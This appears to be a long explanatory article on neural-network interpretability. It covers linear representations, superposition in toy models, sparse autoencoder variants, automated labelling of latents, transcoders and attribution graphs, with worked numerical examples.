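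Adding a direction to the residual stream, as in the refusal experiments, tests whether later layers respond to it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, cites the success of probing and of adding directions as support for linearity, but notes that some representations are not perfectly linear.

### What it means for a concept to have a direction

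Park and colleagues turned the idea into a definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. At its last step, a language model scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of the current vector and that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. Under the definition, a direction represents a two-valued concept if adding it to the current vector changes the probability of that concept but not the probabilities of unrelated concepts.

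Suppose the model is choosing among "king", "queen" and their French equivalents, and someone adds a direction for "female".

| | king | queen | roi | reine | Total French | Total female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| After | 20% | 60% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 75% |

The direction passes the test because it changed the sex of the monarch but not the language. It would have failed if it had also made French more likely.

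Under this definition, a model's predictions don't determine whether two concepts are perpendicular. Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every token's vector and halves the first coordinate of every vector that the model compares with them. All the dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the halving turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are about 127 degrees apart. Park and colleagues therefore choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, are perpendicular. They call the resulting measure of angle the causal inner product, and it links the directions that probes find to the directions that steer the model when added.

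*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The difference matters for superposition because superposition is a claim about directions that are almost perpendicular.

*Beyond the Black Box* also reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds in either all or none of the models that assign exactly the same next-token probabilities. That would make linearity more than an accident of one training run, though separately trained models never match exactly.

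Linearity also depends on what counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Even the code that packed two numbers into one becomes linear if we allow sufficiently exotic features. A researcher who chooses the features after seeing the activations can always make the hypothesis fit, so it is testable only when the features are fixed in advance, as in a probing experiment with labels.

### More features than dimensions

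*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early work by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh on embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent inputs such as words or images. One reason to believe in superposition is that large language models store information about many people of modest fame, probably more people than a layer has neurons, and people are only one kind of thing that a model might represent.

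We can count a network's directions most exactly at its output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, which chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers, or over 31 tokens per dimension. ResNet-18, a vision network, chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. Both models therefore read more directions from these vectors than the vectors have dimensions. But the tokens "cat" and "cats" presumably share most of what they represent, so 128,000 output directions could be built from a much smaller set of features. The count is weaker evidence about the intermediate layers.

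To find out whether training would produce superposition at all, Elhage and colleagues built networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance I, which sets how much an error on it costs. The network has to squeeze the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

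h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions W₁, W₂ and so on. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant bias b and applies ReLU. Training minimises the sum of I × (x − x′)² over all features.

They compared this network with one that lacks the final ReLU. In one experiment the networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without ReLU always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The network with ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by putting some in superposition, first the less important ones and eventually all of them.

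### Five features in two dimensions

With five sparse, equally important features and two dimensions, the trained network points the features at the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 2 and 5 have small positive readings although they are absent, a false signal called interference. Adding a bias of −0.31 changes the readings to 0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12 and 0, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, leaving only feature 1. Its reading is now too low, but the network can correct that by making every direction about 20% longer and adjusting the bias to match.

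| Active features | Raw readings, features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The activations are therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were active at a strength of 0.62, so no method of reading them could distinguish the two cases.

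So the scheme works only if such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

The last row of the table shows that collisions between neighbours are harmless, because features 1 and 2 reinforce each other. When there is no room to make features perpendicular, it therefore helps to put those that often occur together side by side, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that correlated features can be arranged so that interference strengthens the signal, whereas earlier work on toy models mostly treats interference as noise for ReLU to remove. Networks trained on data with correlated features form clusters of related features and circular arrangements, both of which researchers have observed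 in real language models.

The clean-up also weakens real features. Before the directions are lengthened, a feature with a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.19, and one weaker than 0.31 disappears. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this as the general trade-off, in which the nonlinear step that suppresses small interference also shrinks the real values.

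### When sharing pays

The loss of the network without ReLU has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues write as

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it falls to zero when every direction has length 1. The second runs over pairs of different features and is the loss from interference. Without ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds at least as much loss through interference as it removes from the first sum. With ReLU, negative dot products add no loss when only one feature is active, because ReLU sets the resulting negative outputs to zero. A negative bias lets ReLU remove small positive ones too.

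The smallest example has two features of equal importance and one dimension. The network can ignore the second feature and always output its average value, or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means feature 1 and a negative h means feature 2. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Ignoring the second feature gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives no error unless both are active. When they are, the output for each feature is too low by the smaller of the two values, which makes the total expected squared error p²/3.

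| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of ignoring feature 2 | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the crossover falls to 16%, because sharing now risks errors in an important feature to keep an unimportant one. A trained network can also adjust its lengths and biases, so its crossover is different, but sparsity and importance shift it in the same directions.

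The best solution jumps from one arrangement to another because the two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, after the sudden change from ice to water. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was missing, was in superposition or had the dimension to itself, usually with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that the best weights change smoothly over part of this range of sparsity and importance. He also found a solution that stores both features in the same direction when both are common and important.

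Larger networks produced more elaborate shapes. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated the share of a dimension that each feature gets. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one that shares a dimension with its opposite scores ½. The scores clustered at a few fractions, including ¾ for features at the corners of a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle and ⅖ for the pentagon. Similar shapes solve the physics problem of how electrons that repel one another spread out on a sphere.

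Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this elegance was specific to the toy model. The shapes also depend on the features being identical. When one of the five features in the pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

### Thousands of dimensions

Real layers have far more than two dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d.

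This is because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of d small products, about half of them negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the chance of a dot product beyond ±0.2 is less than one in 10³⁴. Someone could draw 10¹⁷ random directions in that space and expect no pair to have a dot product that large.

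Interference accumulates, so we can't conclude that a layer can use 10¹⁷ features. If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, their total interference is about √k/64. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features and a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5.

| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features reported as present |
|---|---|---|
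| 20 | 0.07 | none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 15,000 |

With 20 active features the readings are almost perfect. With 100 there are nearly as many false reports as true ones.

Methods from compressed sensing can do better. This field of mathematics studies how to recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Recovery is impossible in general because many lists give the same measurements, but usually only one of those lists is sparse. Recovering k active features out of n takes a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k). For 100 active features out of 100,000, this is about 700, multiplied by a constant.

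Compressed sensing is good evidence that a small layer can preserve the information, but weaker evidence that the network can use it. Its methods search for the sparsest solution, while a layer has only dot products and a simple nonlinear function. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, recovering every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. For 100 active features, that is on the order of 10,000 dimensions. The width must be this large because the map has to work even for the worst combinations, in which the interference adds up instead of canceling.

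Ordinary text may rarely produce such combinations, but an attacker can look for them. In the toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much this explains about real attacks.

They also used compressed sensing to derive an upper limit on how many features a layer can hold in superposition. If each feature has a fixed probability of being active, adding features also adds active features, and this limit grows only in proportion to the layer's dimensions. Ignoring a constant factor, it is about 22 features per dimension when each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time.

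Cammarata found that smaller vision networks had broader neurons but not more jumbled ones. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy model with equally important features, the number of features per dimension depends on sparsity and hardly at all on size, so a smaller network would store fewer features but pack them just as tightly. The improved networks are harder to reconcile with superposition, because he found almost no jumble in their last layer, where the toy model would lead one to expect it for rare, high-level features.

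### Computing in superposition

Neurons have to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues tested such computation with the absolute value function. One feature needs two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 neurons can therefore handle 20 features if each neuron works on only one feature.

They trained such a network on 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were always active, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active 1% of the time, some neurons served one feature and others served many. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it could have handled with separate neurons for each.

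In one trick it learned, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and its output goes to A with weight ½ and to B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct 1 for A and a false 4 for B. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct 1 for B and only a false ¼ for A. Nearly all the error is therefore in B's output, which a second neuron strongly suppresses whenever A is positive. The final ReLU removes what is left.

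Many of the toy neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so their strongest activations looked clean and only the weaker ones mixed features. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire describe real neurons similarly, as having one main role and some weaker responses. Neurons with a clear main role therefore fit both accounts, which differ over whether the weaker responses carry other features that the model needs. Qwen's loss rose only a little when researchers removed its weak activations, which favours neurons on this point, though the same caveat about rare skills applies.

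*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of simple yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to store the answers. The number of features a layer can store therefore overestimates the number it can compute with.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct early evidence from real models came from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. A probe with k = 1 finds the single neuron that best tracks a feature, and raising k shows whether several neurons together track it better. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

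One group of features consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something else on their own. A model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens and has to recognise the pair. Token pairs are an ideal case for superposition because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron, but only one can end at any given position. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

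The probes found many single neurons that distinguished a compound from pairs that shared only one of its words. When Gurnee and colleagues tested these neurons on a wider range of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those would have labelled it a neuron for the German word for beauty, so describing a neuron by its strongest activations can be misleading.

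Although no single neuron identified "social security", three polysemantic neurons in the same layer did so together. Each fired for many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed pair of tokens. Combinations like this could let a limited set of neurons cover a very large vocabulary, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three.

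They also looked in the weights for a sign of superposition. As in the pentagon, a network that has to filter out interference should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In every model, neurons in the early layers showed this pattern much more than those in later layers. This is supporting evidence at best, because a neuron that responds to only one rare feature also needs a negative bias to stay inactive the rest of the time.

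In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. So a neuron can respond very selectively to French and still account for little of how a large model processes it.

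A feature that takes several neurons to read is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female football player. A model could represent this with three clean neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football, and a probe would need all three. The compound words are stronger evidence of superposition because the individual neurons also fire on unrelated things. Cammarata's rival account, recursive generalization, would require a chain of small steps connecting "prime factors" to "International Covenant" and to German beauty. No such chain is obvious, though he has found hidden links in other neurons that looked just as arbitrary.

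The study covers one family of models, all trained on the same data, and probes give limited insight into causes. Researchers have since extracted many directions that are easier to describe than neurons, and altering some of them changes a model's behaviour. Researchers still disagree about whether this establishes superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* calls superposition the norm in widely used architectures. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a hypothesis and not an established fact in large language models. Their reading is safer because the counting argument is firm only at the output and the other evidence is indirect.

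### What toy models leave open

In a toy model, the researchers know the features because they define them. They make the features sparse, more numerous than the dimensions and readable by a dot product. The experiments show that training produces superposition in this setting, but they can't show that a language model meets the same conditions, since nobody has a list of its true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

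Some details depend on the set-up. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated the experiments and found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other nonlinear functions. The toy loss also penalises every small reading for an absent feature. A real model may be able to ignore small errors that don't affect its predictions, so it could tolerate more interference than the toy model does.

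Many features are plausibly sparse, since most sentences don't mention Martin Luther King or any other particular person. Sparsity is less plausible for properties that every token has, such as the language of the text or a word's position in its sentence. A network could represent its rare features in superposition and keep perpendicular directions for the common ones, as the toy model with unequal features does.

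Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence than they once seemed, because they can have causes other than superposition, wrong axes and the pressures of training. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Some of its neurons will then respond to x + y, and so fire when either number is large. They look polysemantic although the layer represents only two quantities. A neuron may also track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A neuron for wind chill would respond to both cold weather and strong wind, and someone who had never heard of wind chill would report two unrelated meanings.

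No change of axes can undo superposition, so researchers who face it need a set of more directions than there are dimensions. They have to find this set from the activations alone, without knowing how many directions to look for. A complete list of features would be valuable for safety because it would let researchers make claims about everything a model represents, including things nobody thought to probe for.

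## How sparse features are extracted from a trained network

A layer's activations can be used to find more directions than the layer has dimensions. This is a problem in dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing. The goal is to write every activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list, called the dictionary. This is hard because neither the directions nor the weights are known in advance.

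Powerful methods for extracting sparse features already existed. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it can train on billions of examples, which they thought essential. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE processes activations much as an MLP does.

### From activations to a dictionary

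Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages, recorded the 512 MLP activations at 250 tokens in each passage, and shuffled the results. This gave them 10 billion vectors, of which they used about 8 billion. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

For each activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The upper line is the encoder, which turns the n activations in x into m latent activations f₁, …, f_m, where m is usually much larger than n. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Row i of W_e holds the weights that latent i applies to x, and b_e holds one constant per latent, which helps set how large the weighted sum must be before the latent turns on. The lower line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as x̂. Column i of W_d is the direction d_i that latent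 i stands for. The vector b_d is a fixed offset that is subtracted from x before encoding and added back during decoding.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total latent activation multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents on every token and reconstruct x without finding meaningful features.

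For example, in the earlier layer with two neurons, the French novel had activations x = (4, 3). Suppose that b_d is zero, one latent reads and writes along the "French" direction (0.8, 0.6), another along the "legal" direction (−0.6, 0.8), and both have a constant of −1. The totals are 5 − 1 = 4 and 0 − 1 = −1, so ReLU gives f = (4, 0). The decoder returns 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4), and the squared error is 1.

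The SAE can halve the penalty on f_i without changing the rebuilt vector by halving f_i and doubling the length of d_i. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every d_i at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplied each f_i in the penalty by the length of d_i.

Some latents also stop firing during training, and a latent that never fires gets no signal to revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder column and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. With these changes, only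 7% of latents died in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

### Repairs to the penalty

In the example, the French latent came out at 4 although the true strength was 5, because the L1 penalty makes the total loss lower at 4. With λ = 2, an activation of 4 gives a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 8, for a loss of 9, while the correct value of 5 gives a loss of 10. In general, the loss is lowest at the true strength minus λ/2, so the penalty shrinks every active latent as well as switching off the weak ones.

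Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this shrinkage. For each token, they kept the same latents of a trained SAE active and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed x. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were larger on average than the SAE's own.

TopK SAEs use a method introduced by *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, only the reconstruction error. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a penalty weight λ that produces it. TopK SAEs did not show the bias towards small values, called shrinkage, seen in older SAEs. Correcting it in those SAEs closed only part of their gap with TopK, so TopK must also have been choosing better latents.

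But TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, whether the token is a comma or a key word in a legal argument. Two later variants relax this. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so k is the average number of active latents per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, leaving activations above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these thresholds with an L0 penalty, which adds the same amount to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its strength.

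The table compares the methods on two tokens, for three latents with perpendicular directions. The coefficient λ is 2 for both penalties. Under L0, each active latent adds 2 to the loss, while switching off a latent of strength s adds s² to the error, so keeping it lowers the total loss only if s is above √2, or about 1.4.

| Method | Token A, true strengths 5, 2, 0.8 | Token B, true strengths 5, 4, 3 |
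|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |

JumpReLU looks best here, but its thresholds are hard to train. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for most tokens, so ordinary gradients don't show which way to move it. The average loss over many tokens does change, because the threshold passes the few readings closest to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that change from the readings inside a narrow window around the threshold.

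On Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and people found randomly chosen latents from the two about equally interpretable. But JumpReLU gives less control over sparsity. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the encoder's readings, JumpReLU's number of active latents fell as low as 122 against a target of 256, while TopK's stayed fixed by design.

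Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address a different fault. A comma is always a punctuation mark, so an SAE that has latents for both has to switch on two of them at every comma. It can save one by building "punctuation" into the comma latent, and the general latent then goes silent on commas. The wider the dictionary, the more often this pays. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up several reconstruction errors,

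L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents and the sum runs over a series of sizes m, up to the full dictionary. (They also keep a term for dead latents.) The first few latents have to rebuild x on their own, so it pays them to stay general, and later ones can specialise.

They tested this on artificial data in which some features appear only together with a parent feature. In a standard SAE, the parent's latent switched off whenever a child feature was present, but in the Matryoshka SAE it stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE has slightly worse reconstruction and takes a little longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites strong benchmark results for the method but notes that it doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run.

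No variant has replaced the others. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026), a study of reasoning in language models, used TopK to avoid shrinkage, while other recent work still uses plain ReLU.

### Labelling a latent

Training the dictionary produces a numbered list of unlabeled directions. Bricken and colleagues worked out what latent 3450 in their dictionary does by tracing how the model processes Arabic text.

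Several latents together represent Arabic script. Arabic letters often take two tokens each, with latent 3399 firing on the first and latent 3450 on the second. Latent 3450 did not fire on some occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and latent 3134 fired on exactly those.

Bricken and colleagues tested the label "Arabic script" for latent 3450 by scoring every token on how much more likely the text around it would be in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The label therefore fits strong activations very well and the weakest ones poorly, a pattern that also occurs in neurons.

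They then tested how the latent affects the model's output. When they subtracted its contribution, f_i d_i, from the activations and ran the rest of the model, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model generated text that fitted the label.

Few latents are as easy to test as this one, because a computer can recognise Arabic letters but not, for example, text about fantasy games. For the others, a person reads passages that activate the latent at strengths across its full range, along with the output tokens it makes more likely, and proposes a label. The 14-point rubric mentioned earlier gives up to 5 points for how well the strongest activations fit the label, and up to 3 each for the rater's confidence, how well the output tokens fit and how specific the label is.

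Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers have another language model write the labels. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2, building on the method OpenAI had used for GPT-2's neurons. For each latent, Claude received 49 examples, including text where the latent fired strongly, text where it fired weakly, random text, and text where the strongest tokens appeared in other contexts. It then wrote a short explanation. In a fresh conversation, Claude was given only the explanation and 60 new examples, and predicted the latent's activation on a scale from 0 to 9. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

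### What the scores reward

The choice of test examples can greatly change a label's score. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scored highly under OpenAI's earlier method, although it is far too broad. If a text contains "stop" 1,000 times and 100 of these follow "don't" or "can't", the label correctly predicts that the latent fires in those 100 cases but wrongly predicts that it fires in the other 900. A test that draws its examples mostly from places where the latent fires will include few of these errors.

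Random text has the opposite problem, because a label that predicts zero everywhere is nearly always right. A typical latent in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. They therefore included tokens that had strongly activated the latent and put them in other contexts. For the "stop" latent, these would include "bus stop", where the broad label would fail.

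Other tests omit parts of the procedure. For the SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a label fits each activating passage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the latent fires, but they miss cases where the concept appears and the latent doesn't fire. Sort evals need no label. A judge model sees passages that activate each of two latents, then assigns further passages to one of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used sort evals to compare latents with neurons. The test is fairly easy because two latents chosen at random usually have little in common.

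These scores all measure how well a person or a model can predict when a latent fires, not whether the network uses the latent. When Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to a transformer with random weights, the latents had a higher median score than those from the trained model, largely because many of the random transformer's latents fired on a single token.

### Imitating a step

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but it is not much help in working out how the network gets from one point to the next, which reverse-engineering also requires. The direction of an SAE latent usually mixes many neurons. To trace how a latent before an MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to account for all of those neurons, and each neuron's effect depends on the rest of the input.

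A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that replaces the MLP instead of describing its activations. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the vector entering the MLP and z holds the latent activations. The formulas are almost those of the SAE, but the loss compares TC(x) with MLP(x), the MLP's real output, and adds a sparsity penalty as before.

An SAE and a transcoder can extract different units from the same MLP. For example, if an MLP reads a number v and writes |v|, an SAE trained on its output needs one latent, for |v|, because the output contains nothing else. A transcoder with ReLU needs two, one that fires when v is positive and one that fires when v is negative, because a single ReLU cannot compute |v|. The transcoder's latents therefore describe a way of computing the result, whereas the SAE's latent describes the result.

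Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders also make connections easy to calculate. The direct contribution of an early latent to a later one is

z × (d · e′),

where z is the early latent's activation, d is the direction it writes and e′ is the direction the later latent reads. If z is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the early latent adds 1.5 to the later one's total. Only z depends on the input. As with two neurons, the dot product comes from the weights alone, so it tells researchers something general about the model. (Contributions that travel through attention need an extra factor, which does depend on the input.)

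Researchers labeled a latent in GPT-2 small without running any text by taking the dot product between the direction it reads and the initial vector of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded the latent generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is a little narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, but a longer list of tokens or a few test sentences could show what the latent responds to.

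Transcoder latents seemed no less interpretable than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, raters found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Latents as the nodes of a circuit

Several MLPs in a row often strengthen the same property, and a separate transcoder for each layer then has a near-copy of the same latent in every one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

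a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} a¹ + W_dec^{2→ℓ} a² + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ

x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ^ℓ is the approximation of its MLP output. The matrix W_dec^{1→ℓ} holds the directions that latents from layer 1 write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the error in ŷ^ℓ summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations and so shrinks them less than an L1 penalty does. The extra decoder matrices take more memory and compute. For 17 layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs 153 of them, compared with 17 for separate transcoders.

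Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and replaced all the model's MLPs with it. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than that figure suggests, because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy, but the replacement is still far from a faithful copy.

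To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and it holds fixed the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each of the others). Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's by construction, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

With these parts frozen, a latent's total input is the sum of what earlier parts contribute, and researchers can draw this as an attribution graph. The nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors added back. The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the strength of the connection between them.

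One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, latents for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position of the acronym, and these feed latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other latents, active inside acronyms and after an N that opens one, also contribute to this output.

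The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters by directing attention to the other words. The method cannot show this because it holds attention fixed, so it traces the information that moved between tokens without explaining why attention moved it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove the nodes and edges that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. To check the graph against the original model, they change the activation of a group of latents there and see whether other latents and the output respond as predicted. The results were broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

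Anyone can now do this with open models using *circuit-tracer*, the library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It computes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user set latents to new values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have replicated and extended the method.

Researchers still use separate transcoders for each layer, which take less compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits with ReLU transcoders of 163,840 latents per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They also built attribution graphs directly from neurons, so attribution graphs do not depend on learned latents.

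### Choices made before any feature appears

The units extracted depend on where in the network the researcher looks, how many latents they allow, how many may be active at once and which text they use.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where abstract features seemed likely. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way into GPT-4, late enough for the model to have worked out many features but before it specialises in predicting the next token. The choice of layer can also affect how closely latents match individual neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents closely matching a single neuron were rare in the early layers but accounted for over half of all latent activations from the middle onwards.

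A wider dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but with diminishing returns. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, so a 32-fold increase in width gave only about 11 times as many working latents. Some of the extra latents also split concepts that smaller dictionaries represent with a single latent.

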